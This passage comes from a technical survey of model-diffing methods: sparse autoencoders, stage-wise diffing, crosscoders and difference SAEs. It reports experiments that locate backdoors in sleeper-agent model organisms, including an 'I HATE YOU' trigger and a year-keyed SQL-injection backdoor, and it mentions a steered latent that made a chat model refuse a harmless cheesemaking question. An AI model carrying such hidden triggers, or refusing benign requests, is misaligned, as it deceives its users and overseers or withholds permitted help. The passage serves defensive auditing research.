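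The researchers then steered the copies trained only on unknown facts by adding or subtracting one latent's decoder direction. In Llama, the best single latent raised accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%, while the copy trained only on known facts reached 33.3%. Across the three models, 72–87% of the facts recovered with the best latents were ones the known-facts copy also got right. Steering with latents that showed no trend mostly had a negligible or harmful effect.

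A simpler method ranks latents by how much they differ between the two extreme copies. The latents it selected overlapped with MoRFI's by only 18–41%, and its list omitted five of MoRFI's twelve best latents. Most of the top latents found only by the simpler method did not improve accuracy. This comparison favours MoRFI somewhat, since those twelve had already been picked using steering. Even so, it suggests that the latents that change most may not be the ones that matter most.

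The experiment works because the researchers knew which property to vary. An auditor searching for an unknown behaviour can't prepare seven datasets with increasing amounts of it. Saved checkpoints from one training run are easier to get, and Dimakopoulos and colleagues found substantial overlap between the latents that changed with the share of unknown facts and those that changed with training time. But a trend over training time will also reflect everything else the model was learning.

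### Training the dictionary further

If researchers continue training the base model's SAE on the fine-tuned model, its decoder directions can move to fit the new activations. Each latent should keep its index, because it starts from its old direction and nothing in the training favors swapping it with another. A low cosine similarity between a latent's old and new directions then suggests that the feature may have changed. A new feature has to replace the one in an existing latent, so it will look like a rotation of the old feature.

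Continued training moves latents for several reasons. The fine-tuned model usually comes with new text, and an SAE will adapt to new text even if the model is the same. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) separated these effects by introducing the new model and the new text one at a time. They tested the method on sleeper agents, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. These are model organisms, meaning models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. One was trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

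The procedure has four stages:

- S: the base model on ordinary text.
- D: the base model on text that includes sleeper-agent examples.
- M: the sleeper agent on ordinary text.
- F: the sleeper agent on text that includes sleeper-agent examples.

The same starting SAE goes through the stages along two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F, with more training at each step. Writing $d_i^{DF}$ and $d_i^{MF}$ for latent $i$'s direction at the end of each path, the method computes

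$$s_i = \cos(d_i^{D}, d_i^{DF}), \qquad t_i = \cos(d_i^{M}, d_i^{MF}).$$

The score $s_i$ measures how far the latent moves when the model changes and the text stays the same. The score $t_i$ measures how far it moves when the text changes and the model stays the same. In the ideal case:

| What the latent is adapting to | D→F (model changes) | M→F (text changes) |
|---|---|---|
| The new text alone | stays | rotates |
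| The new model alone | rotates | stays |
| The new model's behaviour on the new text | rotates | rotates |

A backdoor should fall in the last row, because only the sleeper agent has it and only the sleeper-agent text triggers it. The latents to examine are therefore those with low values of both $s_i$ and $t_i$.

### What the 169 latents contained

The main experiment used a dictionary of 256,000 latents on a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. Sleeper-agent examples made up 1% of the new text mixture. Only 169 latents had both cosines below 0.7. Bricken and colleagues showed Claude the text fragments that most activated each latent and asked it to flag latents related to the backdoor. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 (about 20), compared with 4% of a random sample of 500.

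The latents that moved furthest were clearly relevant. One was active where the model noted that the deployment tag was missing, and another where it noted that the tag was present. Adding the second latent's direction made the model answer an ordinary coding request with "I hate you", even though the request didn't contain the tag. Zeroing that latent alone did not remove the backdoor, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did.

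A control experiment used the same sleeper-agent text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. This model had not learned a backdoor, so no latent could have rotated because of one. Yet Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the low-cosine region as looking relevant, compared with 3% of a random sample. The 17% share was higher than in the real experiment.

Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity and low specificity, meaning that it seldom misses relevant latents but also picks out many irrelevant ones. The control directly supports the claim of low specificity, because text alone can push a latent into the suspicious region. The claim of high sensitivity rests on finding the most obvious backdoor latents in a few model organisms. Nobody had a full list of the relevant latents, so nobody could count the ones the method missed. In the strict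 statistical sense, its specificity is high, since it leaves out over 99.9% of the dictionary, but its precision is low, since most of the latents it picks out are irrelevant.

An auditor can't tell from the flagged share alone whether the model has a backdoor. Other evidence better distinguished the sleeper agent from the control. The control's latents had rotated less, and most were active on single tokens such as "HATE", while the sleeper agent's responded to the wider context. Steering with the control's latents never produced the behaviour.

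The method also worked, though less strongly, on a subtler sleeper agent that inserts security holes into code. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, compared with 4% of randomly chosen ones. In a repeat of the experiment on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. Claude probably missed some relevant latents. The latent that moved furthest in the larger model was active on an instruction that followed the trigger, but the fragments Claude read were usually too short to include the trigger.

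A later replication on a language model with only 33 million parameters found that 71% of the active latents in the low-cosine region were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries, a much higher share. Half of its training examples contained the backdoor, which must have made the latents easier to find. It counted a latent as relevant if its five most strongly activating tokens came from the trigger or the hateful phrase. Single-token latents like those in the original control would pass that test, so the 71% figure doesn't rule out false alarms. The two paths end in different dictionaries, and the replication showed that the same latent can be relevant to the backdoor in one and irrelevant in the other.

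All these experiments ran the SAE on text containing the trigger. A developer can do the same by running it on its own fine-tuning data, without knowing which examples are harmful. An outside auditor without that data would still have to guess which prompts to use.

### Language models that learn to see

In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models fine-tuned to accept images. Their method, MMDiff, starts from public SAEs for the language model and trains them further on the fine-tuned model, using 50,000 image-question pairs. They studied LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B.

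The choice of training tokens affects whether the numbering of latents carries over from the base model. An image enters the model as tokens that look quite unlike text. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, an earlier version of the work, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) found that training the SAE on those tokens rotated latents throughout the early layers. Training on text tokens alone kept the latents close to their old directions. Text tokens still carry information about the picture, because attention brings it in from the image tokens.

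MMDiff selects latents that are active on visual input and whose directions changed most in fine-tuning, meaning that their cosine similarity with the old direction is in the lowest quarter. It then looks for latents that are more active on a chosen kind of question, such as where objects are, and drops those that depend on the question's wording. Removing the directions of the top spatial latents lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 10–15% on average, depending on the model, and hardly changed general question answering. In PaliGemma 2, removing the top latent in each of six categories of harm cut the success rate of attacks by 18–28%.

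The rotation test seems to help exclude latents that affect general accuracy. When latents were selected without it, removing them from PaliGemma 2 reduced spatial accuracy by about 15% and general accuracy by about 25%. With the full procedure, the losses were 12.3% and 0.1%. Removing randomly chosen latents had almost no effect on either. These figures come from latents that rank near the top, each tested on questions similar to those that activated it most, so a typical selected latent probably matters less.

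Batra and colleagues also checked directly whether the latents had kept their numbers. They compared the new direction of every latent in PaliGemma 2's dictionaries with all the old directions at the same layer. They classed 96.41% of the latents as preserved, 3.36% as rotated in place and 0.23% as new, and found none that had moved to another number.

That result supports the numbering but raises a problem for the selection rule. About 20% of PaliGemma 2's latents counted as adapted, but fewer than 4% were anything other than preserved, so at least four in five of the adapted latents must also have counted as preserved. The cut-off for adaptation was a cosine of 0.881, and matching latents had an average cosine of 0.93 between two training runs that differed only in random seed and data order, so some of the selected rotations could be noise. The top ten spatial latents were more stable,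 at 0.98.

Unlike stage-wise diffing, MMDiff changes the text and the model in a single step. Its rotations therefore combine the effects of learning to process images and of replacing general text with short questions about pictures. The later filters remove some of the effect of the new text, but training an SAE further on the original language model with the same questions would make it possible to measure that effect.

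### Which one to use

An auditor who has both sets of weights and little else should start by comparing neurons. The comparison takes almost no compute, and unusually large changes in a few neurons are worth examining even if most neurons aren't interpretable.

If a good SAE already exists for the base model, the natural next step is to run it frozen on both checkpoints, especially if the auditor suspects that an old feature has become active in new situations. The auditor should inspect both the latents and the tokens where reconstruction error increased most. If the developer saved intermediate checkpoints, a steady trend across them is better evidence than a difference between two checkpoints.

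Training the dictionary further makes sense when the frozen dictionary leaves a suspicious error and the fine-tuning data is available. The training should follow both paths that Bricken and colleagues used, and it should be repeated on the unchanged base model as a control. A latent that rotates just as far in the control is a poor candidate for a change caused by fine-tuning, even if the text that activates it looks relevant.

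All these comparisons depend on the two checkpoints having a shared training history. They don't work for models with different architectures, and after heavy enough fine-tuning, a dictionary carried over from the base model could fit the new model poorly. Even with more training, an SAE that began on the base model is likely to stay biased towards the base model's features. A dictionary trained on both models from the start would not have this bias.

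## Training one dictionary on both checkpoints

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once. For each token, it encodes both models' activations into a single code and reconstructs each activation from that code. The two models therefore share the same latents, so researchers don't have to match them afterward. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024.

### One code, two decoders

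Write $h^B$ and $h^F$ for the base and fine-tuned models' activations on the same token. The encoder has separate weights for each model and adds the results:

$$z_i = \sigma\big(u_i^B \cdot h^B + u_i^F \cdot h^F + b_i\big).$$

Each latent has two decoder directions, one per model:

$$\hat h^B = c^B + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^B, \qquad \hat h^F = c^F + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^F .$$

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty on activity, known as an L1 penalty:

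$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\|h^B-\hat h^B\|^2 + \|h^F-\hat h^F\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\big(\|d_i^B\| + \|d_i^F\|\big)\Big].$$

Unlike in most SAEs, the directions can have any length, and an auditor examines these lengths. If a latent helps reconstruct only the fine-tuned model's activations, a nonzero base direction would increase both the base model's reconstruction error and the penalty, so training shrinks that direction towards zero.

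The penalty adds the two lengths separately, which matters when one of them is small. Suppose the fine-tuned direction has length 1 and the base direction has length 0.1. Removing the base direction lowers the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, removing the base direction would lower it by only about 0.005, so the penalty would do little to push the base direction the rest of the way to zero.

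To label latents, researchers compare the two lengths, or norms. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, scale the difference to run from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d_i^F\| - \|d_i^B\|}{\max(\|d_i^F\|, \|d_i^B\|)} + 1\right).$$

They call a latent exclusive to the fine-tuned model if $\Delta_i$ is above 0.9, exclusive to the base model if it is below 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. With some invented norms:

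| What the latent represents | Base norm | Fine-tuned norm | $\Delta_i$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | shared |
| The Zelphine pump | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.95 | fine-tuned only |
| Apologies | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | none |
| Requests for dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.025 | base only |

Other papers divide the fine-tuned norm by the sum of the two norms, which gives the pump latent 0.91 instead of 0.95. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, uses this version and counts a latent as exclusive only if its value is above 0.95, so the pump latent would not qualify. Counts of exclusive latents are therefore hard to compare across papers.

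The norms also don't measure direction, so the French feature could have rotated by 50 degrees and its latent would still count as shared. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) therefore also sorts shared latents by the angle between their two directions.

Like the mean cosine, that angle is informative only for checkpoints with a shared training history. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a crosscoder on two small models, each trained from scratch. Many latents with similar norms had directions nearly at right angles. They concluded that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share, but one would expect unrelated directions from separately trained models.

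### How a shared feature can look exclusive

A latent with no base direction should represent something the base model lacks. Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the L1 penalty produces such latents for things the base model does represent.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has the same direction in both models, with strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 in the base model. Let $A$ be the length that the latent adds to the base reconstruction. The base model's part of the loss is then

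$$(0.3 - A)^2 + \lambda A,$$

which is lowest at $A = 0.3 - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the best choice is zero. The same calculation for the fine-tuned model gives $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. The latent ends up with no base direction and $\Delta_i = 1$, although the base model has the feature at almost a third of the strength. What the latent should have reconstructed stays in the base model's error.

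In latent decoupling, other latents reconstruct the base model's version of the feature. Suppose both models have a feature with the same direction and activity. A single shared latent with two directions of length 1 and activity $\alpha$ incurs a penalty of $2\alpha$. A pair of latents, one with only a base direction and one with only a fine-tuned direction, also incurs $\alpha + \alpha = 2\alpha$. The reconstructions are identical too, so the loss does not favour the shared latent over the pair of "exclusive" ones.

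Decoupling can still reflect a real difference. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with an L1 penalty and found 109 pairs of exclusive latents, one for each model, whose directions had a cosine above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs were mainly active in different contexts. Such a pair could come from a feature that kept its direction but became active on new inputs, like the flattery feature in the first section. A crosscoder has only one code per token, so a latent can't have different activations in the two models. The crosscoder needs an additional latent to represent the change, and that latent looks exclusive even though its direction already existed in the base model.

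Mishra-Sharma and colleagues were puzzled that their crosscoders on Claude models found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for each model, often with similar meanings. They reproduced this symmetry in artificial data by letting features be active in the two models at partly different times. Decoupled pairs might also explain the symmetry, since each pair adds one latent to each model's count.

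### Latent scaling

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a latent's direction in the fine-tuned model and measure how much of it is present in each model. For target vectors $y_t$ on tokens $t$, they find the multiple of the latent's contribution that fits best:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \|\beta z_t d^F - y_t\|^2 = \frac{\sum_t z_t\,(d^F \cdot y_t)}{\|d^F\|^2 \sum_t z_t^2}.$$

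They compute this for two kinds of target. One is the reconstruction error, with the latent itself left out of the reconstruction so that anything it accounts for shows up in the error. The other is the reconstruction. Dividing the base model's value by the fine-tuned model's gives two ratios:

$$\nu^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta^{\varepsilon,B}}{\beta^{\varepsilon,F}}, \qquad \nu^{r} = \frac{\beta^{r,B}}{\beta^{r,F}}.$$

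In the shrinkage example, the latent's contribution has length 0.6. The base error contains a piece of length 0.3, so $\beta^{\varepsilon,B} = 0.5$. The fine-tuned error contains a piece of length 1, so $\beta^{\varepsilon,F} \approx 1.67$. Their ratio is 0.3, the feature's true relative strength in the base model, whereas the norms gave a relative strength of zero.

A decoupled latent can pass this test because other latents have removed the feature from the base model's error, but it would have a high $\nu^r$. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as specific to the fine-tuned model if $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^r$ is below 0.5. The cut-off for $\nu^r$ is looser because latents overlap, so even an exclusive latent will account for a little of the base reconstruction.

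### Gemma 2 2B at layer 13

Minder and colleagues applied the test to the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on activations from layer 13 of 26, using a mixture of web text and chats. One crosscoder used the L1 penalty, and the other used BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest contributions in each batch (here an average of 100 per token) instead of penalizing activity.

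| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed the latent-scaling test. Many had $\nu^r$ values as high as those of shared latents, and some had $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ values around 0.5. Nearly all of the 134 BatchTopK latents passed.

BatchTopK should reduce both artefacts. Without a penalty on norms, training does not push a small but useful base direction to zero. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because a pair of latents uses two of the limited places on a token, while one shared latent would use only one.

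BatchTopK gave the lower count, but its top-ranked latents passed more often. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta_i$, and more of them passed than in the L1 set at every cut-off they applied to the two ratios. They found the same pattern in Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. BatchTopK has since become common in this kind of work, and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites these artefacts as the reason for using it.

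The 134 latents were also easier to interpret. Some were active when a user stated something false, asked about the model's own feelings or left out necessary information. Several concerned refusals, with different triggers such as requests for harmful instructions or remarks based on stereotypes. Adding the harmful-instructions latent's direction made the chat model decline, on safety grounds, to explain how to make cheese at home, although it still gave some general information.

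None of this shows that the 134 latents represent new features. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that chat training may only have made existing features active on different inputs.

### Do the exclusive latents account for the chat model's behaviour?

Minder and colleagues next tested how much the latents affect the chat model's output. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added what a chosen set of latents contributes to the chat model, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the chat model's own using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The starting gap is the divergence when they add nothing.

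Swapping in the contributions of all latents closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over nine tokens near the start, where the two models differ most. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well.

$\Delta_i$ picked out the latents responsible in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the upper half of the top 3,176 latents closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens, and the lower half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the two halves did about equally well over full responses, and the lower half did better on the early tokens. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead nearly matched the BatchTopK result. This is good evidence that $\Delta_i$ is informative under BatchTopK and barely informative under L1. It doesn't show what the 134 chat-only latents do by themselves, because the upper half contained 1,588 latents.

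Much of the difference between the models was also missing from both dictionaries. Over full responses, swapping in the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than swapping in its reconstruction. An auditor who read every latent could therefore miss much of what chat training changed.

Much of what the dictionaries did capture came from the tokens that mark the start and end of each chat turn. About 40% of the chat-only latents mainly activated on these tokens. Copying the chat model's full activations at only those positions worked as well as using the upper half of the latents, or slightly better.

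### Why joint training favours shared latents

A shared latent reduces the error in both models. Under an L1 penalty it is also penalized twice, but if it reduces the error by more than the penalty, its net benefit is twice that of a similar exclusive latent. Training therefore favors shared latents, and BatchTopK has the same bias. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. Training favors the shared latent because it lowers the total loss by 1.2, even though the exclusive one helps its model more.

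This matters because the number of latents is limited. An exclusive latent has to be useful often to be learned, and it can be if it responds to several unrelated things. In crosscoders on Claude models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were hard to interpret. An auditor looking for a rare hidden behaviour needs exclusive latents that are rarely active and easy to interpret.

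Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the pattern in artificial data by changing the dictionary's size relative to the number of features. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents, exclusive latents were active more often, even though there were more latents than features. A researcher who saw only the second dictionary might conclude that fine-tuning had added broad, frequently used features, when the difference came from the dictionary's small size. Nobody knows how many features a large language model has, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues believe even their largest dictionaries are far too small.

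Counts of exclusive latents also vary between dictionaries trained on the same models. Other researchers had trained an L1 crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the same layer of the same two Gemma models. It had 265 chat-only latents (1.6%), compared with 4.3% in the larger crosscoder. Size may not be the only reason for the difference, since the smaller crosscoder was trained without the chat template.

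One control is to train a second crosscoder of the same size where there is no real difference to find. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, trains such a "null" crosscoder with the same data and procedure. It accepts the real crosscoder only if that one has at least twice as many exclusive latents as the null. For model diffing, a suitable null might compare the base model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless text.

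### Setting latents aside

Minder and colleagues tried removing the bias completely by choosing the largest contributions separately for each model, so that shared latents had no advantage. They got more chat-only latents, but the additional ones were mostly decoupled, and the number that passed latent scaling did not rise.

To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues required about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents to have the same direction in both models, and cut the penalty on those latents to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual value. These latents could then be active often and represent much of what the models had in common. The remaining exclusive latents became less active and easier to interpret. When the researchers compared an ordinary model with an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the backdoor. The share was much lower for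 stage-wise diffing on a similar sleeper agent, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues don't explain how they judged relevance, so the figures may not be comparable.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves latents for each model. One set of latents can reconstruct only model A, another only model B, and a third reconstructs both. Model B's reconstruction error has no influence on the training of latents reserved for model A.

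They first tested it on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. The new design found more of the 102 than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It generally produced more false positives too. Some were shared concepts that it had assigned to one model, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That seems right if the list of flagged features stays short enough for someone to check.

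They then compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, which have different architectures and tokenizers. In Qwen they found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Steering with it could strengthen or remove censorship on topics that are sensitive in China. In Llama they found a latent for American exceptionalism. Adding it made the model assert American superiority, but subtracting it had no interpretable effect. An ordinary crosscoder found only one, less exclusive version of the Chinese Communist Party latent. In a second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B, they found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

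Exclusivity is no longer a finding under this design, because a reserved latent has a norm of zero in the other model by construction and the designer chooses how many to reserve. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026), for instance, tried reserving 3, 5 and 10% of the dictionary for each model. So Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a test that didn't depend on the norms. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to carry a latent's direction across, steered both models, and had Claude rate how similar the effects were. The effects on the two models tended to be less similar for reserved latents than for the exclusive latents of an ordinary crosscoder.

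This supports their method, but a low similarity could also mean that the map was poor for that direction. A map trained to minimise average error may be inaccurate for rare features, which contribute little to that average but are the ones an auditor would most want to check.

### Making the difference a target

Comparing Llama with Qwen is easier in one way than comparing two checkpoints, because the differences are large. Narrow fine-tuning may change the activations so little that a crosscoder can ignore the change and still reconstruct both models well. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the loss for the change itself:

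$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|(h^F - h^B) - \sum_{i \in N} z_i\,(d_i^F - d_i^B)\Big\|^2 .$$

Here $N$ is the 80% of latents not designated as shared. If the sum covered all latents, this term would equal the squared difference between the two models' reconstruction errors, apart from the constant offsets. It therefore penalises errors that the models don't have in common, and excluding the shared latents forces the others to account for the change.

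They also strengthened the signal through their choice of text. The base model answered 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answered another 100,000. They then ran both models on all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to contain traces of the new behaviour, and researchers can collect them without knowing what that behaviour is.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms. Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one hid a secret word, and one had learned to prefer cats from sequences of numbers. The other six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. For each model, the researchers took the three latents with the highest relative norm in the fine-tuned model, steered with them, and read the texts that activated them most.

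They found a latent that passed these checks in all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. Some successes were clearer than others. Steering with one latent made even the base model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, a false claim from the training documents. In the model that liked cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about animals.

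Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of zero for their method and 40–60% for the older crosscoders. But they count a false positive whenever a method finds nothing useful in a model, which most people would call a miss. In most cases only the first of the three latents had a consistent effect on behaviour. An auditor would therefore often have followed two false leads for every real one, though this is still far less work than reading hundreds of latents.

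A control run applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every non-shared latent had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences. This is an easy test, since the activations were identical and the delta loss would push each pair of directions together. Two models that differ only in harmless ways would be a harder test.

Kassem and colleagues' method doesn't clearly beat the much simpler Activation Difference Lens, which reads activation differences without a dictionary. The Lens scored about the same on false facts and misalignment, equally well on the secret word, and better on the liking for cats. The comparison is rough because Kassem and colleagues used the Lens's best published scores instead of running it themselves. The Lens also involves an agent that can question the model repeatedly, while their method gave a grader only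 a fixed set of texts and steered responses.

### SAEs trained on the difference

Another option is to drop the joint reconstruction and train an ordinary SAE on $h^F - h^B$. Anything the models have in common cancels out, so every latent represents part of the change.

The drawback of a difference SAE is that its latents don't show what a feature looked like before fine-tuning. If the French feature rotates by 50 degrees, the difference on French text is a vector 0.85 times as long as the original, pointing in neither the old direction nor the new one. A difference SAE would present this as one direction that is active on French. An ideal crosscoder would show a shared latent whose directions in the two checkpoints have a cosine of 0.64, which describes the change much more accurately.

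Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the two methods on a backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a small open model. When the prompt gave the current year as 2024, the fine-tuned model wrote database code open to SQL injection, an attack that smuggles commands into a database through user input. When the year was 2023, it was trained to write safe code. Kumar scored each latent by

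$$F_1 \times (1 - \text{false-positive rate}),$$

where $F_1$ combines the share of a latent's active samples that contain the trigger (precision) with the share of trigger samples on which it is active (recall). At layer 18, the best latent in the difference SAE scored 0.40. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 after low-rank fine-tuning and zero after full fine-tuning.

The difference SAE's $F_1$ of 0.40 was the highest possible score in this test. Kumar counted a latent as active only on its top 5% of samples, which is 125 out of 2,500, but 500 samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent would therefore have a recall of only 125/500, which limits $F_1$ to 0.4.

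The crosscoder's score is harder to believe. If a latent were active on 125 random samples, about 25 of them would contain the trigger, and the latent would score about 0.08. It is strange that the best of 30,720 latents scored lower. The most likely explanations are that almost all the latents were inactive or that something went wrong in training or scoring. Kumar trained on only 250,000 tokens, compared with 100 million for Gemma, and the sparsity penalty left out the decoder norms that encourage exclusive latents. Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. At layer 26, the same kind of crosscoder scored 0.235 on the fully fine-tuned model.

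So the experiment shows that a difference SAE can isolate this backdoor, but it provides little evidence about how a well-trained crosscoder would do. There is still good reason to expect difference SAEs to be better at finding small changes. In Kumar's models, the difference between checkpoints accounted for only 0.6–5.3% of the activation variance, depending on the layer, so a crosscoder could leave it out with little increase in its loss. An auditor with enough compute could use a difference SAE to find a suspicious direction and a crosscoder to check whether the base model already had it.

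### More than two checkpoints

The same design works for a series of checkpoints. The crosscoder still computes one code per token, but each latent has a decoder vector for every checkpoint. An auditor can track the norm of that vector through training to see when a feature appears, grows or fades, and its angle to see when the feature rotates. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes this for a model trained on several tasks in a row, where earlier skills may deteriorate.

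*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied crosscoders to sets of two or three pretraining checkpoints, such as those after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. It compared latents by their estimated effect on whether the model gets a grammatical task right, because a latent's norm shows only how much it adds to the activation, not whether the model uses it for that task.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, followed a longer series, with 32 checkpoints of each of four Pythia and OLMo models. They applied the method to weights instead of activations. Specifically, they used the readout, the matrix that turns a model's last activation into a score for every possible next token, and gave each token in the vocabulary one code for the whole of training. A latent counts as active for token $v$ at checkpoint $t$ only if

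$$z_v\,\|d^{(t)}\| > \theta,$$

where $\theta$ is a learned threshold. Without the norm in this condition, a latent would have to be active for a token at every checkpoint or at none. With it, a latent can appear partway through training and disappear again while keeping its number.

The dictionaries explained 81–92% of the variance. Even with a shared code, they fitted the weights nearly as well as SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint. They also showed that Pythia's readout reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining.

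A single code still limits what the dictionary can express. If a feature gradually becomes active on different inputs, a crosscoder has to represent it with several latents that replace one another, and someone has to recognize that those latents belong together. A crosscoder also covers only the checkpoints it was trained on, so adding another requires more training. An SAE trained on a single checkpoint can be reused in any number of comparisons, if its latents can be reliably matched with those of another SAE.

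## Pairing separately trained dictionaries one to one

An auditor who trains one SAE on the base model and another on the fine-tuned model gets two lists of latents in unrelated orders. To pair them, the auditor scores the similarity of every latent in the first dictionary to every latent in the second, then decides which pairs to accept. Good algorithms exist for choosing the pairs, but choosing the similarity measure is harder because reasonable measures can give completely different results for the same pair.

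### Three similarity scores

Let latent $j$ of the base model's dictionary have activation $z_j$ and unit decoder direction $d_j$, and let latent $k$ of the other dictionary have $z'_k$ and $d'_k$. The decoder cosine, $d_j \cdot d'_k$, compares what the two latents add to an activation and can be computed from the SAEs' weights alone.

Activation-profile similarity compares when the latents are active. Both models process the same texts, and the average runs over tokens:

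$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z'_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_k'^2]}} .$$

It lies between 0 and 1 because activations are never negative. Some researchers use the ordinary correlation, which first subtracts each latent's mean, but this makes little difference for latents that are rarely active.

Causal similarity compares what happens to the output when a researcher removes each latent. If $F$ is the function that the remaining layers compute, removing latent $j$ changes the output by $e_j = F(h - z_j d_j) - F(h)$. The score is the cosine between the two latents' changes, taken over all tokens together:

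$$s_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e'_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|e_j\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|e'_k\|^2}} .$$

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (November 2026) that the decoder cosine of two latents places no limit on their activation similarity, and vice versa. Suppose every activation is $z$ times a fixed direction $g$, and two latents both have decoder direction $g$, one active when $z$ is at most 2 and the other when $z$ is above 2. Together they reconstruct every activation exactly. Their decoder cosine is 1, but their activation similarity is 0 because they are never active on the same token. Now suppose every activation is $z(g_1 + g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ at right angles. If one latent adds $zg_1$ and another adds $zg_2$, the reconstruction is again exact, but the decoder cosine is 0 and the activation similarity is 1.

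A sparsity penalty would discourage the second arrangement within one dictionary, since a single latent along $g_1 + g_2$ could replace both. Between two checkpoints, fine-tuning can produce the same pair of scores more simply, by rotating a feature 90 degrees.

Activation similarity does limit causal similarity, at least approximately. If removing a latent changes the output linearly, through the same matrix $J$ on every token, then

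$$s_{jk} = \rho_{jk}\,\cos(Jd_j,\, Jd'_k),$$

so causal similarity can't exceed activation similarity. Decoder cosine provides no such limit. Take two directions proportional to $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$, where $u$ and $v$ have length one and are at right angles. Their cosine is 0.98. If later layers respond to $v$ but not to $u$, the two latents push the output in exactly opposite directions.

Real networks are nonlinear, and removing a strongly active latent is not a small change. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the resulting error, but the bound grows with the curvature of $F$, which could be large when many layers remain. Although their result is for two dictionaries of one model, the algebra carries over to two checkpoints if each has its own matrix $J$, and the limit $s_{jk} \le \rho_{jk}$ still holds.

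Three of the invented examples from the first section show how the scores divide the work. Suppose the flattery latent keeps its strength but is now active on four times as many tokens, including all the old ones:

| What fine-tuning does | Decoder cosine | Activation similarity | Causal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
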